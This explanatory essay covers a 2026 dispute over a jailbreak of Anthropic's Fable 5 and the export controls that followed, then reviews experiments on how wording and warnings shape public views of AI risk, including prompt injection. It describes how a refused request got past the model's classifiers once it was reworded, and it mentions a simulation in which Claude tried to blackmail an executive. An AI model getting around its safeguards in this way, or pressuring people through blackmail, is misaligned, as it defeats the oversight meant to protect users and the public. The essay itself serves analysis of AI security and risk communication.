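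Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created bug bounties for Microsoft and the Pentagon, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the researchers had not bypassed any guardrail. They had asked for the kind of help defenders need every day to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. In her view, Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defending software. She also expects many foreign models, which US export controls cannot reach, to match it soon.

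Moussouris had also seen export controls go wrong before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of sensitive technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it accidentally covered vulnerability reporting and responses to attacks, and she spent years helping to negotiate exemptions.

Moussouris's post is the most useful independent evidence on the report, because she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. But Anthropic chose her, and readers cannot check her description against the original. Her claim that nobody bypassed a guardrail is debatable, because Fable 5 refused the researchers' first request and helped after they reworded it. Even if the help was harmless, they got around a restriction. She argues more convincingly that the restriction may have been too broad.

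Some coverage left out her distinction between defensive work and a bypass. Fortune (2026) called the finding a "security flaw" and reported that she had found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. This makes it sound as if she agreed that there had been a jailbreak.

Other security specialists supported her conclusion. On 14 June more than 80 of them signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Two days later, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the number at nearly 150. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organised the letter. Moussouris notes that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report. Their signatures are therefore better evidence of how they valued the models and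 viewed export controls than of how severe this bypass was.

The government described the problem in much stronger terms. In The Atlantic's *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*, a White House spokesperson calls the jailbreak "very serious" but says the details are classified. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, which is much more serious than anything Anthropic or Moussouris described. Axios reported only that at least five other companies had called officials, so Fox Business may have wrongly credited those companies with finding the workaround.

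David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, took a milder view, writing on X that the issue was serious but "should be easily resolved".

The government's best argument concerned the abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. If rewording a request had got past Fable 5's classifiers once, officials could reasonably fear that another attempt would reach abilities no other public model had. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not fully answer this concern, because it covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained. Anthropic wrote that the method had revealed no abilities unique to Mythos. A better test would apply the method to much harder hacking tasks, but neither side seems to have published one.

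### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials cared most about who could use the model, since the government had approved each of these organisations, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

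In Fortune (2026), Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass said the department had worked to keep America the leader in AI "while safeguarding our security". He did not say how serious the jailbreak was.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method in over 99% of cases. It admitted that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was probably too pessimistic about blocking the reported method, but she was right that the attempt would weaken the model for defenders.

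Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, government testers thought well of the safeguards that other officials had considered inadequate. However, the public learned of CAISI's opinion through Anthropic, and safeguards that are strong overall can still fail in a particular case.

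Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June. His announcement on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Frenkel and Swanson report that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for its models, and inform it of malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that he gave no criteria for reimposing the controls.

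Anthropic restored access on 1 July. A claim then spread on social media that it had withdrawn the models again on 2 July, but no primary source confirms this. Anthropic's post records the restoration but no later withdrawal. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026), posted on 18 July, quotes an Anthropic announcement that Fable 5 would be included in more subscription plans from 20 July and that other subscribers would "continue to have access". This makes a lasting withdrawal very unlikely but does not rule out a brief interruption.

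The dispute also led Anthropic to propose a way of scoring jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Assessors would consider four things:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks the same method works for.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
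- Discoverability: how easily somebody else can obtain the method.

Under this proposal, the Amazon bypass would receive mixed scores. By Anthropic's account, the capability gain was close to zero and the method was narrow. But rewording a request takes little skill, although Moussouris says the researchers had to do several further steps by hand. The method was also easy to find once the press had described it. Anthropic had not yet explained how to combine the four scores. Averaging them could produce a medium score that neither Anthropic nor the White House would have accepted in June. Unlike the labels "narrow" and "very serious", the proposal does at least separate what an attacker gains from how easily they gain it.

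### Which words led to which decision

The Amazon finding reached senior officials as a "jailbreak", but the published accounts of Lutnick's letter do not mention a jailbreak among his legal grounds. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds. One was a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that applies when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

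The law firm Mayer Brown describes a worldwide licence requirement on this basis as unprecedented. The Commerce Department had previously taken the view that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown lists three of the department's advisory opinions to that effect.

Two news agencies that saw the letter described it differently. Reuters reported that Lutnick acted because officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary and only cited laws on that kind of risk. Both descriptions are defensible, since Lutnick named a risk without explaining why he thought it was real.

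The order applied to any "foreign person", which covered every foreigner in every country, so Anthropic had no quick way to comply except turning the models off. If the order had only required a fix for the jailbreak, Anthropic could have worked on its classifiers while the model stayed online. It was already blocking foreign adversaries, so it could have continued much as before under an order to keep out China.

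The government had not published the letter when Just Security discussed it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. On 18 June, four members of Congress, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision. They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and requested answers by 26 June.

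In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce under secretary, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said CAISI does the department's assessments of AI models.

Anthropic may have hurt itself by calling the bypass "narrow", which it meant as a technical description of how much the bypass unlocked. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes another source as saying that the company's first position was that "this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve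 the matter.

This is the most direct evidence that wording affected the outcome, but it is weak because almost all of it comes from anonymous people who were defending one side after the event. Even accounts of the launch differ. Someone close to Anthropic told Axios that the government did not object to the release, but two days later the company was claiming explicit approval. The difference matters when judging whether the government had changed its mind, because not objecting is a weaker commitment than approving.

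Other causes could explain the decision even if wording had no effect. The administration had already fought with Anthropic over military uses of its models. A couple of weeks before the launch, it had threatened export controls because a foreign company with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before the public release of Fable 5. Officials may also have found the warning more convincing because it came from one of Anthropic's largest investors.

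The closest comparison is OpenAI, which initially released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers that month after a government request, according to Spencer Fane. Officials therefore wanted limits on at least one other powerful model that had no reported jailbreak dispute. However, Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties rather than a request, and two cases cannot show whether the jailbreak, the earlier quarrels or the companies' behavior explains the difference.

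Lutnick later spoke of the episode in terms of trust, saying of Anthropic in September, "They've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

The accounts also do not show how the dispute affected the public's perception of risk. They record what officials, executives and security specialists thought, but nobody seems to have surveyed Fable 5's users before and after the shutdown. Those users could have concluded that the model was dangerous, that the government had overreacted, or both.

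## Experiments on wording, metaphors and warnings

The Fable 5 dispute cannot show how much the word "jailbreak" affected anyone's judgement, but experiments can isolate the effect of wording by randomly assigning readers to different versions of a text.

Equivalence framing changes the wording but not the facts. For example, a writer could report Anthropic's best result for one version of its browser agent as "1.4% of attacks succeeded" or "98.6% of attacks failed". Emphasis framing changes which facts a text stresses. One article about AI agents might focus on how much better the newest models resist prompt injection and another on the lack of a complete fix, and both could be accurate.

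Readers who become more worried after learning about a danger may be reasoning well, but their worry should not depend on whether a report says "1.4% succeeded" or "98.6% failed", because both give the same information. Analogies fall between these cases because they change the wording but also suggest facts. For example, comparing prompt injection to phishing suggests that an alert person could spot the attack.

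### Human-like and neutral wording

Journalists and companies often write that a model "thinks", "understands" or "decides". Critics argue that such language makes AI seem more capable than it is. If so, it could matter for security, because people who believe that an assistant understands its instructions may expect it to recognise a trick.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 815 Americans who had no background in computer science. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. For 718 of them, the articles explained either LLMs or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. These articles came from real publications, and the researchers edited them into a human-like version and a neutral one. For example, the text states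 that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version, and "the mechanisms behind them" in the neutral one.

The other 97 participants read unedited excerpts about the dangers of AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive. Hou and colleagues added this group to check that a single reading session could change people's views. Without this group, a finding that wording made no difference might only mean that opinions about AI are hard to shift in under an hour.

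The questions produced 13 outcomes covering who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good or bad for society.

### What a Bayes factor means

Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data:

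Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

Suppose a friend has either a normal coin or one with heads on both sides, and tosses it five times. It lands heads every time. A two-headed coin would always do this, and a normal coin would do it once in 32 tries, so the Bayes factor in favour of the two-headed coin is 32.

This does not mean that the coin is 32 times as likely to be two-headed as normal, because that also depends on how plausible the idea was beforehand. The five tosses raise the probability to about 3% if only one coin in a thousand has two heads, and to 97% if both kinds were equally likely at the start.

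Hou and colleagues use a convention in which a Bayes factor between one third and 3 is inconclusive, one above 3 is moderate evidence, and one above 10 is strong evidence. Researchers can also invert the Bayes factor to measure the evidence that there is no effect. An ordinary significance test cannot do this, because a study that finds no difference may simply have been too small.

The calculation requires an assumption about how large a real effect would be. Hou and colleagues assumed that a small but meaningful effect would be about one eighth of the width of the answer scale, or half a point on a five-point scale.

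### What Hou and colleagues found

Human-like wording had little or no effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured "no difference" for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other, whether AI will match human teachers. The danger text did change some views. The table shows the three outcomes most closely related to security.

| | Safety testing works | AI is good for society | Humans could lose control |
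|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor for "wording makes no difference" | 7.96 | 8.21 | 7.14 |
| Change after the danger text (five-point scale) | −0.32 | −0.40 | −0.14 |
| Bayes factor for "the danger text changed the answers" | 36.87 | 147,324 | 0.68 |
| Change in the four other groups | +0.13 to +0.27 | +0.05 to +0.13 | −0.29 to −0.75 |

The figure of 147,324 indicates overwhelming evidence of a change, but the change was only 0.40 points, less than the half point that Hou and colleagues had considered small but meaningful.

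These Bayes factors for the danger text also come from comparing one group's answers before and after reading. Before reading, people said how far safety testing could eliminate flaws, prevent hacking and protect people from harm. Afterwards, they said how far it could prevent harmful uses, false statements and unexpected outcomes. Some of the fall could therefore be due to the change in questions.

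The other four groups answered the same questions, and their confidence in safety testing rose slightly while the danger group's fell. The other groups' views of AI's effect on society also improved slightly. On both outcomes, the danger group ended up about half a point lower than the average change in the other groups would predict. The danger text therefore probably changed people's minds modestly.

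The same comparison changes the interpretation of the loss-of-control results. Scores fell in every group, almost certainly because the later statements were more extreme (for example, that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off). The danger group's score fell least, which suggests that the text may have made people more worried about losing control, although Hou and colleagues' own test was inconclusive.

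Only one question, whether testing can prevent an AI system from being hacked or broken into, dealt directly with security. Participants answered it only before reading the danger text, so the experiment cannot show whether the text changed that belief.

The evidence against an effect of wording is good but not conclusive. Hou and colleagues tested whether this result depended on how large they assumed a real effect would be. When they assumed effects half as large, only two of the 13 outcomes for LLMs still gave moderate evidence of no difference, and most of the others became inconclusive. Wording could therefore have a small effect. A single session also cannot measure the effect of encountering human-like descriptions of AI for years.

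Uneven exclusions are another weakness. Hou and colleagues removed anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine reading questions correctly, which excluded 38 of the 200 people who read the neutral text about LLMs and 25 of the 200 who read the human-like one. The two remaining groups differed before reading, with average scores of 1.84 and 2.20 on whether AI is good for society. Comparing changes in scores instead of final scores reduces this problem but may not remove it.

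Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation in their own words, before and after reading. Hou and colleagues write that there is strong evidence that the danger text led participants to use more human-like language, but the Bayes factor they report for this is 2.671, which is inconclusive by their own convention.

### Product descriptions and labels

Trust in a product bears more directly on whether people connect an assistant to their email than opinions about AI in general do. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose from pairs of invented AI products, such as two personal assistants or two drone systems. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, was described in human-like terms and the other in neutral terms.

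The wording made almost no difference overall. Participants picked the product with the human-like description 51% of the time, both when choosing which product they would trust for themselves and when choosing which would give its users better results.

The results varied by product. In the first of the two studies, more people trusted the drone systems when the description was neutral. In both studies, about 55% to 57% preferred the human-like description of the personal assistants, even though the type of human-like language differed. Inie and colleagues wrote that the assistants "knew" or "believed" things in the first study and that they acted independently in the second.

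The preference for human-like assistants matters because, of the eight product types Inie and colleagues tested, personal assistants are the closest to the AI agents that prompt injection threatens. The preference was unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the number of product types tested, but it amounts to only about six more people in every hundred choosing the product.

The design also could not measure how much people trusted either product. Participants had to choose one, and some said they had picked the lesser of two evils. One said they would rather trust AI to transport goods than to transport people. A description might make people trust both products more without affecting which one they chose.

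In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) had two groups, 478 people in total, read guidelines that differed in a single label, "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI. Participants then judged situations involving AI that helps people drive. The label did not significantly affect how much they blamed the AI when things went wrong, how confident they felt about using it, or their overall acceptance of the technology.

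Two of the eight questions about acceptance did show a difference. People who read about "trustworthy" AI more often agreed that it would be easy to learn to use and that it cares about human well-being. The difference in ease of learning was only just significant and could easily be a chance result among eight questions. The difference in well-being was clearer, but the "trustworthy" guidelines had told participants that such AI should care about ethical norms. Participants may have been repeating what they had read, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the guidelines.

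The label had no measurable effect on whether people intended to use the technology, which is the most useful result for security. Companies that advertise a "trustworthy" assistant may gain a warmer image without persuading more people to use it. The finding comes from research on cars, though, and people may judge a chatbot differently.

### Stressing benefits or dangers

Changing which facts a text emphasises has had clearer effects. The danger text in Hou and colleagues' experiment is one example. They chose it partly because of an earlier survey experiment by Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen (2025).

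In May 2024, Palm and colleagues gave Americans a short definition of AI. Some then read an invented news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI for health care, jobs, public safety and education. Others read an article of similar length about AI's risks in the same areas, and a control group read nothing more. The positive article raised people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, and the negative one lowered them by 0.80.

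The negative article also increased support for government regulation by 0.21 points and reduced trust in science, while the positive article did neither. People seem to have responded more strongly to bad news, so a warning about a flaw may influence opinion more than an announcement of improved safeguards.

The two articles differed in many arguments, so the experiment cannot show which arguments mattered. Palm and colleagues also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so it lost nobody this way, and the groups that read one may therefore have contained more patient or interested people.

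The length of a message seems to matter. The 2021 research note *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* tested single sentences, one presenting AI as social progress and one as a "Pandora's box". People who read the progress sentence were more likely to support developing AI, by 59% to 55%, a difference Palm and colleagues described as small. Pictures, including menacing robots from films, made no difference. A frightening headline may therefore have less effect than a frightening article, although the two experiments took place years apart and used different questions.

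Messages about a narrower topic can have similar effects. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, presented AI's environmental impact to 2,142 Americans as either positive or negative. The positive message made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI-based technology. This suggests that accounts of a specific security flaw could also affect policy views.

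*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two German experiments on AI as a source of scientific information that varied wording and emphasis together. In the first, 862 people read a news-style article. Readers trusted AI more when the article emphasised progress rather than risk, and machine-like wording increased trust further. In the second, 868 people talked to a chatbot, and human-like cues made them feel more socially connected to it, which indirectly improved their opinions.

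The first German experiment seems to conflict with the finding that wording has little effect, and its result is the opposite of what critics of human-like language fear. But the studies measured different outcomes. Hou and colleagues asked about AI's role in society, while Silva Luna and colleagues asked about AI as a source of information and describe their effects as modest. Together, the studies suggest that human-like wording does not have one consistent effect, and that a result for an article may not hold for a conversation.

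### Risk messages for health chatbots

The closest experiment to a security warning concerned health advice. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detailed messages work better than the usual brief notice that AI can make mistakes.

They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. A baseline group of 116 people saw only the standard notice. The other 384 read a series of cards about risks, each with a short explanation, an example conversation and a description of what was wrong with the chatbot's answer. The cards differed in two ways, which gave four versions:

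- They described either risks of LLMs in general or risks specific to health.
- They either did or did not include an explanation of why the risks arise, such as the fact that LLMs generate text from probabilities.

All participants then viewed the same five scripted conversations about topics such as diabetes, loneliness and healthy eating. Finally, they rated how much they trusted chatbots for health information and how confident they were in deciding when to use one.

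The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Researchers usually consider an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | Trust in chatbots for health | Confidence in deciding when to use one |
|---|---|---|
| Risk cards against the standard notice | −0.45 | −0.14 (could be chance) |
| Health risks against general risks | −0.26 | +0.06 (could be chance) |
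| Explanation of causes against none | −0.21 (could be chance) | −0.06 (could be chance) |

The cards reduced trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. The researchers had predicted that the cards would also make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, but confidence stayed the same or fell slightly.

Many participants wrote that they would be more careful and check important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how. One participant felt that LLMs seemed too unreliable to be useful unless people had a structured way of using them.

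A fall in trust may not be an improvement, because some people may have trusted chatbots about the right amount. Zhou and colleagues found some evidence that the cards corrected misplaced trust. In the baseline group, people who did worst on a short test of AI knowledge trusted chatbots most and felt surest about when to use them. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people. The cards increased confidence only among people who already knew more about AI.

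That result about confidence is fairly robust, but the test of AI knowledge had only two questions. Confidence also may not be the right goal. Zhou and colleagues measured how sure people felt but not how good their decisions were, and someone who becomes less sure after learning about risks may be deciding more wisely.

The baseline group also skipped the card exercise. The other participants rated how important each risk was and wrote down their thoughts, so they could easily guess that the researchers were interested in risk. Some may have reported less trust because they thought it was the expected answer.

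Specialists often begin their accounts of prompt injection by explaining how LLMs generate text, as David C did for the NCSC. In this experiment, a similar explanation neither clearly reduced trust nor helped people decide when to use a chatbot. Explanations of prompt injection may work differently, but people who understand why a system fails do not necessarily know what to do about it.

Warnings about specific uses may work better than general ones. Compared with the standard notice, the cards made people less likely to prefer a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions and for help with a disability or illness. They had no clear effect on preferences for companionship, where people preferred chatbots regardless. Similarly, a warning about email access might matter more to someone about to connect an inbox than a general notice that AI has security risks.

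### A threat and a usable response

Zhou and colleagues connect their results to the Extended Parallel Process Model, an older idea in health communication. According to this model, people who receive a warning judge whether the threat is serious and could affect them, and whether they can do something that would work. People who believe in the threat but see no useful response tend to deal with their fear by avoiding the subject.

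The model predicts that a warning needs to describe both a threat and a response. Zhou and colleagues cite a review that combined 127 papers and found that frightening messages generally work, and work better when they also explain how to respond.

Many health warnings imply an obvious response, such as quitting smoking. It is not obvious how people should respond to a warning that a chatbot may be wrong, because the same chatbot may be adequate for explaining a recipe and dangerous for choosing a medicine. Knowing how to respond to prompt injection is even harder, since the victim may never see the attack.

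The warning "Hidden text on a web page can take control of your AI assistant" is accurate, but it describes only a threat. Some readers will ignore it, and others may stop using assistants even for harmless tasks. Adding "watch out for suspicious pages" recommends a response that does not work, because readers cannot see the hidden text. Adding "Log out of your bank before you let the assistant browse" gives them a practical way to limit the damage.

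The reverse mistake is to tell people how to respond without convincing them of the threat. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment disagreed about whether the risks applied to them. One felt aware of the risks and worried mainly about other people, and others blamed users for sharing too much or not giving the chatbot enough information. People who think only careless users fall victim have little reason to restrict an assistant's access.

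Timing also affects whether people can act on a warning. In HAT-Lab, an alert that interrupted people when the output was suspicious worked better than a disclaimer at the start, although people still missed most of the problems. A warning shown with a permission request can give readers a decision they are able to make at that moment.

### Tests of metaphors

None of the experiments above compared different analogies. The most extensive work on metaphors for AI comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies communication about social issues. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research with 8,255 people on how to explain bias in AI systems. The researchers first tried seven metaphors in interviews, including an amplifier that distorts sound, a rigged game and a saw that cuts further off course if set up badly. They then tested a smaller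 set of messages in three survey experiments with 7,867 adults.

Interviews are a sensible first step, because people can take a metaphor in unexpected ways. In the surveys, participants had to keep a message on the screen for at least 30 seconds before answering questions, and the analysis compared their answers with those of a control group that read nothing. A difference could therefore come from the metaphor or from the facts about AI that accompanied it. Comparing a metaphor with one of the plain definitions of AI in the first survey would isolate the metaphor's effect better.

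A pilot survey of 250 people tested five definitions, all based on the idea that AI finds patterns in large amounts of data. People answered the same nine questions before and after reading one, and their understanding improved. The researchers conclude that reading such a definition is enough to improve understanding. But every participant read a definition, so some of the improvement could have come from answering the questions twice. Only 21% said their understanding had changed.

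One of the two most effective definitions added that AI does not have awareness or consciousness as humans do. People who read either definition focused less on AI as a conscious being. This suggests directly correcting a misconception might do more than replacing "thinks" with "processes" without comment. A writer who compares prompt injection to phishing could likewise add that the user may never see the message.

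No experiment described here tested different ways of telling people about a jailbreak or prompt injection, and there may be no direct test of this. The nearest older test concerns firewalls, programs that control which connections a computer accepts. In *A Brick Wall, a Locked Door, and a Bandit* (2011), Fahimeh Raja and colleagues designed firewall warnings that used a physical security metaphor and compared them with warnings based on those of a popular firewall. People understood the new warnings better, had a better sense of the risk and were more likely to make a safe choice.

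This is encouraging for analogies, but the new warnings also used pictures, so the metaphor may not explain all of the effect. The metaphor also suited the decision unusually well, because a person facing a firewall warning has to allow or block a connection, much as they would open a door or keep it locked. It fits AI agents less well. People often want an agent to read strangers' messages, and a door cannot let in the useful text while keeping out the harmful instructions.

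### The missing experiment

A direct test could give two groups common explanations of prompt injection, one comparing it to a scam and the other to SQL injection. A third group would read an explanation without a comparison. All three texts should be equally long and contain the same facts: outsiders can hide instructions in a web page or email, an assistant may follow them, and no complete fix exists. They should also end with the same advice, such as limiting what the assistant can access. Otherwise, differences in the facts or advice could affect the results.

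Few people know what SQL injection is, so the text that uses it as a comparison would have to explain it, which would make the text harder to read. The researchers should therefore test all three texts on a small group first. This difficulty is partly a finding in itself, because a comparison to something unfamiliar may not help the public at all.

The researchers should measure comprehension, perceived risk and behaviour separately, because they can change in different directions. The predictions in the table are guesses based on what each comparison implies.

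| Outcome | How to measure it | What might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Could a software update remove the problem? Would the user see the hidden instructions? | Readers of the SQL text expect an update to solve it, and readers of the scam text expect to notice the attack |
| Perceived risk | How likely is the harm, and how bad would it be, for you and for other people? | Scams seem more likely to happen to the reader because they are familiar |
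| Behaviour | Which accounts do people connect to a simulated assistant? Which of its requests do they approve? | Readers of the scam text check messages more carefully but leave the assistant's access unchanged |

The behavioural test needs many harmless requests and only a few unsafe ones, because participants would soon become suspicious of everything if most requests were attacks. Researchers should also count how many harmless requests people refuse, as Hossain and colleagues did. Repeating the test a week later would show whether the effect lasts.

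The size of the groups depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. A standard design accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none and has an 80% chance, or power, of detecting a real one. The number of people in each group is then approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false positives, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For a d of 0.2, the formula gives about 390 people per group, or nearly 1,200 for all three. The difference would be about this size if people approved 50% of unsafe requests after reading one text and 40% after reading another.

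Fewer than 80 people per group would be enough to detect an effect as large as the fall in trust in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 0.45 standard deviations. But two explanations with the same facts will probably differ much less in their effects than a set of risk cards and a brief notice. Hou and colleagues had about 350 people in each group when they combined the data for both technologies, enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. For LLMs alone, they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 or larger.

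The researchers would need to recruit more than 390 people per group, because some participants fail attention checks. Hou and colleagues lost about 9% of theirs, and Dorsch and Deroy lost more than 20%. Testing three outcomes also makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance. Correcting for that with a stricter significance threshold for each outcome would raise the requirement to about 520 people per group.

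A larger version could also give only half of each group advice on dealing with the threat, to test whether the advice matters more with one comparison than with another. Detecting a difference of 0.2 in the effect of advice would take about four times as many people as detecting a difference of 0.2 between two texts.
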